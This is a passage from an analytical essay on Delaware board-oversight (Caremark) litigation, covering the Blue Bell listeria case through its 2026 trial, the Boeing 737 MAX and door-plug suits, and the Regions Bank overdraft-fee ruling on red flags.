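Marchand obtained the minutes through a books-and-records demand (a shareholder's statutory request to inspect company documents) and sued in August 2017. Vice Chancellor Slights dismissed the suit in September 2018. He noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for consumer complaints, and an outside laboratory and auditor. Kruse and Bridges also reported regularly to the board on operations. In his view, Marchand's real complaint was that these controls had worked badly, which is not a valid oversight claim.

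The Supreme Court reversed. Strine agreed that a court should not grade a monitoring system after the fact, but he asked whether the *board* had one. He inferred that it did not from six allegations:

- No committee of the board dealt with food safety.
- No regular process or protocol required management to keep the board informed about food safety practices, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule for considering food safety risks, such as every quarter or twice a year.
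- Management received warnings in the period before the deaths, and the minutes contain no sign that it passed them to the board.
- Management gave the board some favorable information about food safety but withheld important reports that presented a much worse picture.
- The minutes contain no suggestion that the directors discussed food safety regularly.

Strine did not require any one of these arrangements. For example, a board could do without a food safety committee if it received a regular report. Blue Bell's problem was that it had no substitute for any of them.

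The directors' main defense was that food safety law already governed the plants. Blue Bell had to meet federal and state requirements, government inspectors visited regularly, and management received the results. Strine replied that such rules are not usually aimed at the board. Blue Bell had followed only some of them, and even full compliance would show only that managers were meeting the plants' legal obligations, not that any information from the plants reached the directors. The inspections arguably hurt the defense, because government officials had been documenting problems for years while the board heard about none of them.

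The directors also pointed out that management regularly briefed them on "operational issues." Strine thought this argument exposed the weakness of their defense, because managers at any company will mention operations at nearly every board meeting. If that were enough, no board could ever fail the test. A monthly report on production volumes and costs can omit the one fact that would lead a director to halt production.

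Slights's reading was reasonable. Blue Bell had controls, and by looking at the company as a whole, a lawyer can describe almost any missing system as one that exists but works badly. Strine's answer works because it depends on how the directors would have learned of a serious food safety problem, which a judge can check without knowing anything about making ice cream. But a board can satisfy that test with little effort, as the SolarWinds directors later did.

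Marchand had also sued Kruse and Bridges as managers, for knowingly disregarding the risk of contamination. To bring that claim without first asking the board to sue, he had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of its fifteen votes. Slights had counted only seven. Strine found the eighth in W. J. Rankin, whom Kruse's father had hired as an assistant in 1981 and later promoted to chief financial officer. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Slights had given weight to Rankin's vote against Kruse when Kruse wanted to remain both chairman and chief executive, but Strine considered suing someone a much bigger step than voting against him.

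### What the decision requires

At a minimum, Strine wrote, a board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable board-level system for monitoring and reporting. The system has to cover the company's central compliance risks, but as in *Caremark*, the directors choose its design.

The decision does not make directors liable simply because harm occurs. Strine cited a 2015 ruling that dismissed a suit against General Motors' directors even though the company's conduct had led to customers' injuries and deaths. GM had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the shareholders thought it should have been better. If Blue Bell's directors had received a quarterly food safety report, discussed the positive tests and approved a cleaning plan that turned out to be inadequate, the same three people might have died, but the directors would probably have won. Jones Day's *Delaware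 Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, stressed that the facts were unusual and that oversight claims remained very hard to win.

Strine used the phrase "mission critical" in one sentence near the end of the opinion, where he called food safety at Blue Bell "essential and mission critical." He did not define it or offer a test for recognizing such a risk in another company. He didn't need to, because Blue Bell sold a single product (apart from the frozen yogurt mentioned in a footnote) and could do well only if customers trusted it to be safe. Nobody could plausibly argue that the directors had been busy with a more important danger. The directors of Allis-Chalmers, however, could have said that turbine prices were one concern among dozens, and *Marchand* gives little help in ranking the risks of a company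 like that.

It also leaves open whether a deadly risk that no law regulates would count, because Strine identified a failure to monitor compliance at a company whose industry had to follow detailed federal rules on sanitation and hazard control.

### From the reversal to the trial

The 2019 decision let Marchand collect evidence and try to prove his allegations. The case took almost seven more years to reach trial, partly because Blue Bell's board gave it to a special litigation committee, a group of directors with authority to decide what the company should do about a suit brought in its name. Companies often use such committees to end a case, but this one investigated and decided that Blue Bell should pursue the claims itself, so the company became the plaintiff against its own leaders. Marchand died in 2022, and in 2024 the committee handed the case back to his estate. Frank Favia, a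 partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, told Bloomberg Law that the company's change of sides had strengthened the plaintiff's position. Federal prosecutors had meanwhile charged Kruse over the outbreak, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and paid a fine.

In 2025 Blue Bell argued that a 2020 settlement of a separate lawsuit over the outbreak, for $60 million, had also released the claims in *Marchand*. This was an odd position because any damages in a derivative suit would go to Blue Bell. Cook rejected the argument on December 10, 2025. Blue Bell had said nothing about the settlement's effect on the case for more than five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025).

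Most oversight suits that survive a motion to dismiss end in a settlement, often funded by insurers. Even the trial of Meta's directors over the company's handling of user data stopped on its second day when the parties settled. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) says Blue Bell went to trial rather than settling because its insurance for directors and officers was "skimpy". A settlement has to bring money into the company. When an insurer supplies it, the directors don't have to pay and avoid the risk of a judgment that they acted in bad faith. Without an insurer, they must find the money themselves, because the company would only be paying itself. Marchand's estate put the damage to Blue Bell at $346 million, according to a local radio report, KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell’s Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026). Directors facing a claim of that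 size, under a doctrine that usually favors them, had good reason to go to trial.

### What the witnesses said

The trial began on February 24, 2026. Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports on food safety and sanitation. He described staff and production meetings twice a week, monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, and an "open door" policy for managers with concerns, according to *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (Kay, 2026).

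The most damaging testimony about Kruse came from Andy Kollman, who was quality control manager during the outbreak and had since become vice president of operations. After the US Army, an important customer, complained about high levels of coliform in samples of Blue Bell's products, Kollman tested finished ice cream for pathogens. In 2011 Blue Bell found possible listeria. *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (Kay, 2026) reports Kollman's testimony that Kruse then shut down further testing and the company sold the products.

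If Kollman is right, Kruse had stopped the tests and also decided what the directors heard, which was a more basic problem with relying on management than forgetfulness. Being able to go to Kruse did not help a manager who was concerned about Kruse's own decision. A rule requiring the quality control manager to report test results directly to the board might have bypassed Kruse.

On February 27, Cook turned to the notes that a director, Dorothy McLeod MacInerney, had taken at monthly meetings in the years before the outbreak. They covered many aspects of the company in detail but did not mention listeria or the Army's concerns over coliform. Cook told her this suggested that the board had not discussed coliform or the Army's audits at its meetings, at least before early 2015. MacInerney remembered two meetings at which the board discussed coliform. "I can't prove it, but I was there," she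 said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Board’s Scant Listeria Notes Raise Questions* (2026). She added that minutes did not always record everything the directors discussed. That is true of most minutes, but her own notes were detailed enough for the omission to count as evidence, and she wrote them at the time, whereas she testified more than a decade later.

Rankin, the former chief financial officer, said the minutes of the weekly production meetings routinely described how the company would deal with inspectors' findings. Blue Bell did not send those minutes to its outside directors, though they could ask for them. Board meetings lasted ninety minutes, and managers were supposed to present information "at a high level." Paul Ehlert, another longtime director, said he was confident in the reports because he personally knew the people who gave them.

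The witnesses also contradicted Marchand's account of February 2015. Rankin recalled directors discussing the first reports of listeria among themselves, and MacInerney testified that the board discussed the cases "extensively" at two meetings that month. Rankin conceded that no minutes showed such a discussion at the first meeting after the reports. Even if the directors' memories are accurate, the discussions came after six years of inspection findings and two years of positive tests.

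### The question left for Cook

Testimony ended in late March, and the lawyers gave closing arguments on July 28. Blue Bell's side argued that coliform levels had no connection with listeria. KWHI reported that Cook saw an "extraordinary tension in the evidence" between that argument and management's decision to start testing for pathogens after the Army complained about coliform.

He also asked the defense whether a system of "loose, unwritten expectations," with management free to decide what to report, could satisfy the duty the Supreme Court described in 2019. James Yoch, a lawyer for the directors and officers, answered that the Supreme Court had considered only allegations, whereas the trial evidence showed that food safety information did reach the board. Yoch acknowledged that the reports might have left out the Army's sanitation concerns. He then argued that even an utter failure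 of oversight would not make the directors liable unless they knew they were failing in their duties.

*Stone* supports him on that point. In 2019 Strine held only that the missing system allowed an inference of bad faith, and at trial the court has to weigh that inference against the testimony of directors who say they trusted the managers. Ehlert's explanation helps both sides, because it is evidence that the board relied on personal trust where it should have had a system, but also that at least one director sincerely thought he was being told what he needed to know.

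Outside observers mostly expected the directors to win. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for them "highly probable," but noted that their testimony had raised doubts about the reporting system. Observers disagreed about how much the ruling would matter. Favia thought it could set concrete precedent for a mostly theoretical source of liability, on questions such as what evidence proves bad faith. Jim Beha of the law firm Baker Botts thought that even a loss for Blue Bell's leaders would add little, because any board that discusses safety risks at all has already done more than Blue Bell's allegedly did. The ruling's effect will depend largely on its reasoning. If Cook finds that the board had no system but still rules for the directors because they honestly trusted management, later boards will have a defense that the 2019 decision seemed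 to take away.

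## The Boeing 737 MAX case, 2018 to 2022

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of its planes, applying the reasoning of *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell decision from two years earlier. The parties agreed to settle a month later, so no court decided what the directors had known.

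### The crashes and the months between them

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off the coast of Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had forced the plane's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to correct for the MAX's tendency to pitch upward because of where its engines were placed. But the software depended on a single sensor, so a faulty reading could activate it, and Boeing had not explained it well enough to pilots and regulators, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, for 20 months. In 2020, Boeing estimated its losses at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation-related costs.

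Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, led the shareholders' suit. They had already obtained about 44,100 company documents, and much of their case concerned what the directors did after the Lion Air crash, while airlines were still flying the plane. Zurn recounted their version in an opinion of September 7, 2021. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the board about the crash a week later. He assured the directors that the MAX was safe, and management later sent messages disputing press reports that blamed MCAS. The board held its first call about the crash on November 23, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors considered an internal investigation but put it off while regulators carried out theirs.

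### A board with no regular reports on safety

Zurn measured Boeing's board against the same features that Strine had looked for at Blue Bell. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The directors pointed to the audit committee, which was responsible for risk in general, but it dealt mainly with financial risk, and its yearly compliance reviews did not cover airplane safety. Safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda either. When the directors discussed the MAX before the crashes, they talked mostly about its production schedule and sales.

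Boeing also had no protocol that required management to report to the board on safety. Directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it, and those reports were usually favorable. Employees had no established way to bring safety complaints to the board. People lower in the company had seen warnings. In a 2012 simulator test, for instance, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic.

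The directors submitted 88 exhibits to show that the board had attended to safety. Zurn took the shareholders' allegations as true, found that the exhibits did not contradict them, and concluded that the shareholders had a claim under the first branch. A year later, SolarWinds' directors won dismissal largely because two of their committees were responsible for cybersecurity. Boeing's directors could not show that anyone on their board had an equivalent responsibility for airplane safety.

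### Evidence of what the directors knew

Under *Marchand*, a court can infer bad faith from a lack of oversight structures alone, but Zurn also had evidence from the directors themselves. Joel Friedlander, the shareholders' lead lawyer, later told her that "the board's own words" had directly met the requirement to show a guilty state of mind.

In an internal email after the second crash, one director proposed that the board devote a whole meeting to quality and safety, which suggested that he knew it had not been doing so. David Calhoun, the lead director at the time of the crashes and later chief executive, told the press that the board had considered grounding the MAX after the Lion Air crash, but the documents showed no such deliberation. Fortune reported that Zurn counted four misstatements by Calhoun. If directors claim credit for oversight they never carried out, a court can infer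 that they knew they should have done it.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. An email that a director wrote after 346 people had died is weak evidence of what he thought two years earlier, when the FAA certified the plane. Calhoun's statements may also have been an attempt to protect the board's reputation, and they are weak evidence of what the other directors knew. The directors complained in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that Zurn had ruled on a partial record that lacked the complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks.

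### The first crash as a warning

Zurn also upheld a claim under the second branch, for ignoring a red flag. Boeing's lack of a reporting system didn't matter here, because the directors knew without one that a new plane had crashed. Zurn's opinion, as quoted in Fortune, said the Lion Air crash raised questions about MCAS "that the board should have heeded but instead ignored." As Zurn read the documents, the board treated the crash as an anomaly, a public-relations problem and a source of lawsuits, and did not ask whether the plane was safe or whether its own oversight was good enough.

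The directors had a better defense here than on the first branch. They had received updates, held a call and discussed an investigation, and the FAA was still allowing the plane to fly. A month after the Boeing ruling, another judge dismissed the Marriott suit because that board had made a flawed effort rather than none. The business judgment rule would normally protect even the February decision to postpone an investigation, since postponing was itself a decision. But by then the directors knew that one plane had crashed and that people were questioning its software. They were relying on assurances from the managers whose work was in question while airlines kept carrying passengers on the same model.

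Friedlander summarized the ruling as accepting that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response fell short. Since *Stone v. Ritter*, "should have been aware" has not been enough for liability. The difference mattered little when the court was only deciding whether the suit could continue. At trial it could have decided the case, because a director who honestly believed what Muilenburg said might have been gullible but not acting in bad faith.

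### Why the officers left the case

The shareholders had also sued Boeing's officers, alleging that they failed to monitor safety, disregarded red flags and covered up risks. Zurn dismissed those claims on a procedural ground, because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing that the board was incapable of impartially deciding whether to sue the officers. They had shown this only for the decision whether to sue the directors, a majority of whom faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

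Zurn therefore did not find that the officers had done their jobs. The result was still strange, because the managers closest to the design of the MAX left the suit while outside directors such as Caroline Kennedy, who had joined the board in 2017, remained. Muilenburg also remained a defendant, but in his role as a director. Zurn also dismissed a claim that the board had wrongly let him keep unvested stock awards when he left.

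### Approval by the regulator

The ruling goes further than *Marchand* in one respect. Government inspectors had repeatedly found violations at Blue Bell's plants, but the FAA had certified the 737 MAX and did not ground it after the first crash, so Boeing's directors could argue that an expert agency had approved the plane. Zurn held that a product's compliance with regulations on paper does not mean that the directors have met their own duty to monitor its safety.

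A board that relies on a regulator's approval may be relying on what its own managers told the regulator. The FAA delegates much of its oversight to Boeing employees, so its approval of the MAX rested partly on the company's own work. In January 2021, Boeing agreed with the Justice Department to resolve a criminal charge over the FAA's evaluation of the plane. Boeing promised to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, according to *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a ruling on a later suit. The directors of an AI developer would have the same problem if a government agency approved a model based on the developer's own tests.

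The case also showed that a large company with many products can have a mission-critical risk. Boeing had more than 150,000 employees and made airliners, weapons and satellites. Its directors had far more to monitor than Blue Bell's did, but Zurn readily concluded that the safety of passenger planes was essential to the company. She did not have to decide which of Boeing's lesser risks the board's duty would also cover.

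### Who paid the $237.5 million

Mediation began four days before Zurn's ruling, and the parties reached an agreement in principle on October 6, 2021. Under the terms in Boeing's (2021) notice to shareholders, the defendants' insurers would pay the company $237.5 million, less legal fees. Neither the directors nor Boeing would have to pay anything, according to OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021). The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) awarded the lawyers $18.26 million, leaving Boeing about $219 million.

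The settlement was the largest recovery in a Delaware oversight case, but it was only about 1 percent of what Boeing said the crashes had cost it, and 43 percent of the $550 million in available insurance. Boeing could draw on $280 million of that coverage for other claims, such as a pending suit by investors, and legal costs would have reduced the total further if the case had continued. Friedlander said the shareholders would have gotten no insurance money if they had insisted that individual directors contribute.

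Two shareholders objected, out of more than 96,000 who received a paper notice. One of them, Walter Ryan, owned about $6 million of Boeing stock and wanted the directors to pay something themselves. His lawyer pointed out that Muilenburg had left with $62 million and argued that even $1 million from him would have discouraged other executives. Zurn answered that nobody had found the directors liable, and that a trial victory could not have produced the settlement's changes to Boeing's governance. She thought those changes and the insurers' money were worth more to Boeing than an admission of fault. That is a sound reason for Boeing to settle, but it does not address Ryan's point about deterrence. A director at another company could conclude that the worst likely outcome of an oversight suit is an embarrassing opinion and a payment by an insurer.

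### What Boeing agreed to change

By the time of the settlement, Boeing had already made some of the changes on its own. In 2019 it formed a board committee on aerospace safety and an internal safety organization, and it later appointed a chairman who was not the chief executive. For the most part, the settlement tightened these arrangements and made it harder for Boeing to abandon them:

| Subject | Already in place | What the settlement required |
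|---|---|---|
| Board committee | An Aerospace Safety Committee | Only independent directors as members, with relevant expertise as far as possible |
| Internal safety organization | A Product and Services Safety Organization, reporting to the chief engineer and the board committee | An ombudsperson to whom employees can take safety concerns in confidence |
| Reports to the committee | Some reporting by management | Reports at least twice a year, covering employees' complaints, FAA directives and important communications with the FAA |
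| Reports to the full board | Some reporting by management | A report from the chief aerospace safety officer at least twice a year, and news of the committee's work |
| Directors' expertise | Two directors with a background in aviation, engineering or product safety | A third such director, and never fewer than three |
| Chair and chief executive | Two different people | A bylaw requiring the separation |
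| Executive pay | Safety measures count toward it | Continued use of those measures |
| Public disclosure | Voluntary | An account of the safety improvements since the crashes |

The required reports most directly address the failure Zurn had described, because managers can no longer leave safety out of what they tell the board. The ombudsperson gives employees, including those who do safety work on the FAA's behalf, another way to raise concerns. The ombudsperson can also consider complaints of interference with that work, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms. But the ombudsperson reports to the chief aerospace safety officer, not to the board, so employees' concerns still have to pass through a manager to reach the directors.

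Ryan also wanted the board to hear regularly from someone who had flown the newest plane or its simulator. Zurn asked why better reporting would not achieve the same thing, since the first branch requires directors to receive information but not to be experts. Friedlander thought expertise mattered too, because directors may not understand the significance of the reports they get. The settlement put experts on Boeing's board but did not make expertise part of the legal duty, so other companies do not have to do the same.

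The commitments were also temporary. The ombudsperson program had to last five years and the other measures at least four. If the four years ran from the final judgment of March 22, 2022, Boeing has been free to drop most of the commitments since March 2026. The board was receiving regular safety reports by January 2024, when a door plug blew off another Boeing jet in flight. Zurn dismissed the suit that followed the blowout in August 2026.

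### What a trial would have had to decide

The directors denied all wrongdoing, and the final judgment ended the case without finding that they had breached any duty. A trial would have tested whether the documents gave a complete account. The shareholders did not know what managers had told directors orally, what legal advice was under the many redactions in the papers Boeing gave them, or why Boeing had not done its own investigation of the first crash. Boeing's board was also likely to appoint a special litigation committee, as Blue Bell's had, and that committee might have settled for less.

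Causation would also have been difficult to prove. Friedlander conceded that it would be very hard to show that a better reporting system would have kept the defect out of the plane before the Lion Air crash. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger, but the damages for it would be much smaller. If the board had grounded the MAX in November 2018, Boeing would still have had to pay for the first crash, fix the software and compensate airlines for idle planes. The damages could cover only the additional losses caused by the directors' inaction, including the liability for the second crash and perhaps some of the cost of the long grounding.

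No court had previously explained how to calculate that difference or how much of it an outside director should pay. Cook will face similar questions if he finds Blue Bell's directors liable.

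## What counts as a red flag, 2019 to 2026

Directors breach the second branch of the oversight duty by knowingly ignoring a red flag. The crash of a new airliner is hard to overlook, but most bad news reaches a board as one line in a long presentation, alongside management's assurance that it is dealing with the problem. Judges have to decide which such reports obliged the directors to act. The rulings on Regions Bank in September 2025 and Boeing in August 2026 took different approaches to that question.

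### Boards that heard and did little

Three suits survived motions to dismiss in the fifteen months after *Marchand*. Shareholders of Clovis Oncology, a drug developer, alleged that its directors ignored signs that the company was breaking the rules for reporting a drug trial's results. In *Hughes v. Hu*, the company's audit committee hardly met and so couldn't learn much, which puts the case close to the first branch. In *Chou*, the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler, allegedly ignored several warnings about the illegal repackaging of cancer drugs.

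AmerisourceBergen hired a law firm after one warning, but its board did not record what the firm found or what the directors did about it, according to Weinstein, Richter and Ranga in *Caremark Claim Survives Board’s Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*. To review the suit, the board appointed a new, independent director as a one-person special litigation committee. The director concluded that the suit wasn't worth pursuing, and the court dismissed it in 2023.

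At Walmart, the warning was in a plan that management gave the board. In 2011 the company settled with the Drug Enforcement Administration over its handling of controlled drugs, and the agreement ran until March 2015. The plan, presented in January 2012, was to comply by January 2017, nearly two years after the agreement would end. According to Weinstein, Richter and Epstein's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers and Directors*, the compliance team estimated its projects would cost $40 million but received $11 million. For the purposes of the motion to dismiss, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster inferred that the directors knew Walmart was not complying and did not make it comply. Walmart had also blacked out the substance of some minutes, and Laster assumed that the missing passages favored the shareholders.

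Laster's ruling of April 12, 2023 decided only that the shareholders had not sued too late. He treated each day that directors knowingly fail to act as a new breach, so ignoring a problem for years does not by itself protect a board from suit. He also wrote that a company may find it hard to deny that a legal risk is central to its business if its own risk management system lists the risk as central, or if the company boasts in public about how well it handles that risk.

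Imperfect compliance is not enough to hold directors liable, however. In 2024 the court dismissed a suit against the directors of TransUnion, a credit bureau. The court distinguished a flawed effort from a conscious disregard of duty, and saw an even wider gap "between imperfect compliance and purposeful lawbreaking." Zurn later quoted the opinion at length in the Boeing case.

### Regions Bank's overdraft fees

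Regions charged overdraft fees to customers who had enough money when they made a purchase. Suppose a customer with $100 spends $60 by card, and the bank approves it. A $50 payment then goes through before the purchase settles, so the purchase overdraws the account by $10 and the bank charges a fee. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that Regions had illegally charged such fees from August 2018 to July 2021. Regions denied the findings but paid $191 million, including about $141 million in redress for customers. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a shareholder sue thirteen current and former directors to recover that money for the company.

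In February 2019 Regions' directors considered a Federal Reserve bulletin on unfair overdraft practices, and in October two committees resolved to change the order in which the bank processed payments. In November the audit committee received a draft lawsuit from Jeffrey Lee, the bank's former deputy general counsel. Lee wrote that the overdraft fees were illegal, that Regions had fired him for objecting to them, and that executives were keeping them until they could replace the revenue. Regions settled with Lee that month and hired the law firm Buckley to review the practice, but continued charging the fees for another twenty months.

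McCormick's decision widened the test in three ways. She accepted a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, although Weinstein and colleagues point out that earlier judges had often treated such complaints as mere accusations. The directors had reasons to distrust the whistleblower, Lee. He also accused Regions of discriminating against him by promoting a woman, and the chief executive saw him as someone who created problems. But Lee's job had been to identify legal risks, and he explained in detail which law the fees broke.

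McCormick also considered weak warnings together. The Federal Reserve's bulletin was probably not a red flag on its own, but it became more significant once a senior lawyer had told the directors that the bank was doing what the bulletin warned against. But other banks' settlements did not count as separate red flags without a sign that the board had learned of them, and neither did senators' letters asking about overdraft fees or urging banks to suspend them during the pandemic. She also dismissed the claims against four directors who had retired before Lee's draft arrived.

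Her largest change was in how she treated delay. The directors argued that they had responded to Lee, just not as quickly as the shareholder wanted, and Delaware courts had usually left the timing of a response to the board. McCormick answered that people sometimes delay on purpose, and that consciously prolonging a practice the board knows to be illegal supports an inference of bad faith. She contrasted the case with *Clem v. Skinner*, a 2024 dismissal in which the Justice Department had asked about a company's insulin billing without accusing it of breaking the law, and the board had met several times to oversee changes. Hiring Buckley did not resolve the question in Regions' favor, especially since the bank had redacted the substance of the firm's advice.

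The inference about delay rested mainly on the CFPB's finding that Regions "could have stopped charging these fees sooner" but kept them while it looked for other revenue. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal*, McCormick called this an unusual fact that distinguished the case from those in which slow boards had won. The finding is strong evidence, but it describes the bank rather than each director's intentions.

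The board's minutes partly close that gap. In December 2019, a month after Lee's draft arrived, the head of the audit committee told the board that the changes would take 14 to 18 months. The directors were agreeing to more than a year of illegal fees if they believed Lee, or approving a project schedule if, as they now argue, they thought the law was unsettled. McCormick acknowledged that their arguments might eventually succeed, but she could not weigh them before hearing evidence.

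The directors tried to appeal before final judgment. McCormick refused permission in October 2025, noting that her court had dismissed nearly 80 percent of oversight suits since *Marchand*. In December, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal in *Turner v. Brewer* (2025) because the case did not meet the strict conditions for an appeal at that stage. The court did not decide whether McCormick's reading of the oversight duty was right.

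### The door plug and the reports before it

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX that had just reached 15,000 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Federal investigators found that four bolts were missing from the plug. Spirit AeroSystems had supplied the fuselage with defective rivets, and workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the bolts and opened the plug so that the rivets could be replaced. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back, and there was no quality inspection or record that the plug had been opened.

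The FAA grounded 171 planes and capped MAX production at 38 a month. Its audit listed 97 alleged failures to comply with requirements, some of them at Spirit. Pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma then sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. Zurn, who had let the earlier Boeing suit proceed in 2021, dismissed this one on August 13, 2026. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that she had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court and returned to the lower court for the case. All three were among Boeing's defense lawyers or were law partners of those lawyers.

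The funds did not argue that Boeing lacked a reporting system. By then the board met at least every two months. At each meeting it discussed airplane safety, and management reported on quality and safety risks in the commercial airplane business. The Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on manufacturing risks, recent incidents, employees' safety complaints and repairs to defective work. The company aimed to tell directors about a significant incident within 24 hours. The audit committee received a yearly report on legal compliance.

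The funds used these reports as their evidence. They filled 95 pages with presentations and updates from three years, and argued that nearly every one was a red flag. Zurn sorted the alleged warnings into seven subjects and rejected them all:

| Subject | What the directors heard | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Many workers were new and inexperienced after the pandemic, and recruiting was the hardest in decades | A business risk, not evidence of lawbreaking |
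| Suppliers | Spirit was delivering flawed fuselages, and Boeing would need about twelve repair stations to fix them | A business risk |
| Rework and work done out of sequence | The share of work that had to be redone had risen since 2022, and supply problems were delaying steps on the assembly line | A business risk, and to be expected in complex manufacturing |
| Debris left inside aircraft | Levels were above Boeing's own control line | No alleged connection with the blowout |
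| Tools and parts | Auditors found weak control of tools, and workers might have installed unapproved parts | No alleged connection with the blowout |
| Retaliation | Employees who did safety work on the FAA's behalf alleged interference and retaliation | No alleged connection with the blowout |
| Records | The FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of compliance actions; workers kept wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete | The funds did not show that the board knew the FAA's notices concerned records of removed parts, and management was already working on the false certifications |

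Several of these subjects do match what happened at Renton. The workers were inexperienced with door plugs, the rivets came from Spirit, the plug was open because of rework, and nobody recorded its removal. So the warnings closest to the accident failed for other reasons, and three of the four failed because Zurn classified them as business risks. That classification is open to question, because the same defect can be both a business problem and a sign of a legal one. The board's papers presented Spirit's fuselages largely as a problem of repairs, cost and delay, but the FAA's audit later alleged that Boeing and Spirit had violated its manufacturing quality control requirements.

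Her ruling on the FAA's notices also gives companies an incentive to report vaguely to their boards. The directors knew that their regulator had opened investigations and taken formal action, but they were protected because they didn't know what these were about. One might have expected directors of a company that had recently resolved a criminal charge to ask. The SolarWinds directors also benefited from not knowing, because nobody had told them about the password.

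### The resulting test

Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's note, distills the opinion into a short list. A report or other warning is a red flag only if:

- it reached the directors;
- it signaled that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm;
- it made the need for the board to act so clear that ignoring it would suggest a conscious disregard of duty; and
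- it was closely related to the harm that followed.

The directors must then have consciously ignored the warning. A warning has to meet every condition, which is why the funds gained nothing from 95 pages of reports that each met only one or two. Suppose directors learn that a factory is illegally dumping waste and do nothing, and the company later loses money when a machine at the same factory explodes. The first three conditions may be met, but the warning does not support a claim for the cost of the explosion unless the dumping was connected to it.

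The opinions Zurn cited for the second condition disagree about whether a red flag must involve a legal violation. She took the words "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma" from a second Walmart ruling of April 2023, and they seem to cover a grave danger that breaks no law. But in the same footnote she quoted the *TransUnion* opinion, which requires "legal violations so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith." Although she did not have to choose between them, her treatment of the workforce and supplier warnings suggests that a lawful danger would have to be extreme before she counted it.

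### A repeat offender with good paperwork

Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the funds' broader theory that a company that does wrong, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Boeing was a good test of this theory because it had promised regulators and shareholders after the MAX crashes that it would change. If the directors could now win by pointing to the committees and reports that came out of those promises, paperwork would be enough to excuse them even though the factory still sent out a plane with bolts missing.

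Zurn replied that accepting the funds' argument would turn Boeing's extensive reporting from "a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." She also adopted a line from the directors' brief: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Her reasoning is convincing as it applies to the volume of reports. If each candid update could later support a claim of bad faith, lawyers would advise boards to ask for fewer of them, and the second branch would undermine the first. The past crashes did not lower the standard either, because they had a different cause, software, and the directors' state of mind before 2024 is separate from the earlier board's.

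Her reply is weaker on the false certifications. Boeing's 2021 agreement with the Justice Department required controls over manufacturing records, so the directors knew of a legal obligation. The audit committee's 2022 report described training, new tools and an analysis of causes. The 2023 report said that violations had stayed steady since 2021 and that these efforts had not yet produced "meaningful improvement." The risk was specific and had lasted for years. Zurn nevertheless saw a problem that management was working through, and noted that the reports did not say the board needed to act. She did not say how many more years without improvement would have changed her answer, and her reasoning leaves managers largely free to decide when their own lack of progress becomes the board's responsibility.

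Even so, the evidence of bad faith was weak. The 2023 report attributed much of the problem to confused employees, and a director could honestly have expected more training to help. In October 2023 the board had approved a $100 million investment in Spirit to steady its finances and operations. The funds also claimed that the directors had knowingly set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally, as in the Massey Energy case. But they did not allege that the targets were illegal, and Boeing had postponed them when problems arose. In April 2022, for example, it planned to build 38 MAX planes a month by the end of the year, and by December it had moved the date to mid-2023.

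Boeing's board also responded much faster than it did after the Lion Air crash. The safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection on January 18. This response could not excuse ignoring an earlier warning, but it makes it hard to argue that the board used its committees only for show.

### Can Regions and Boeing both be right?

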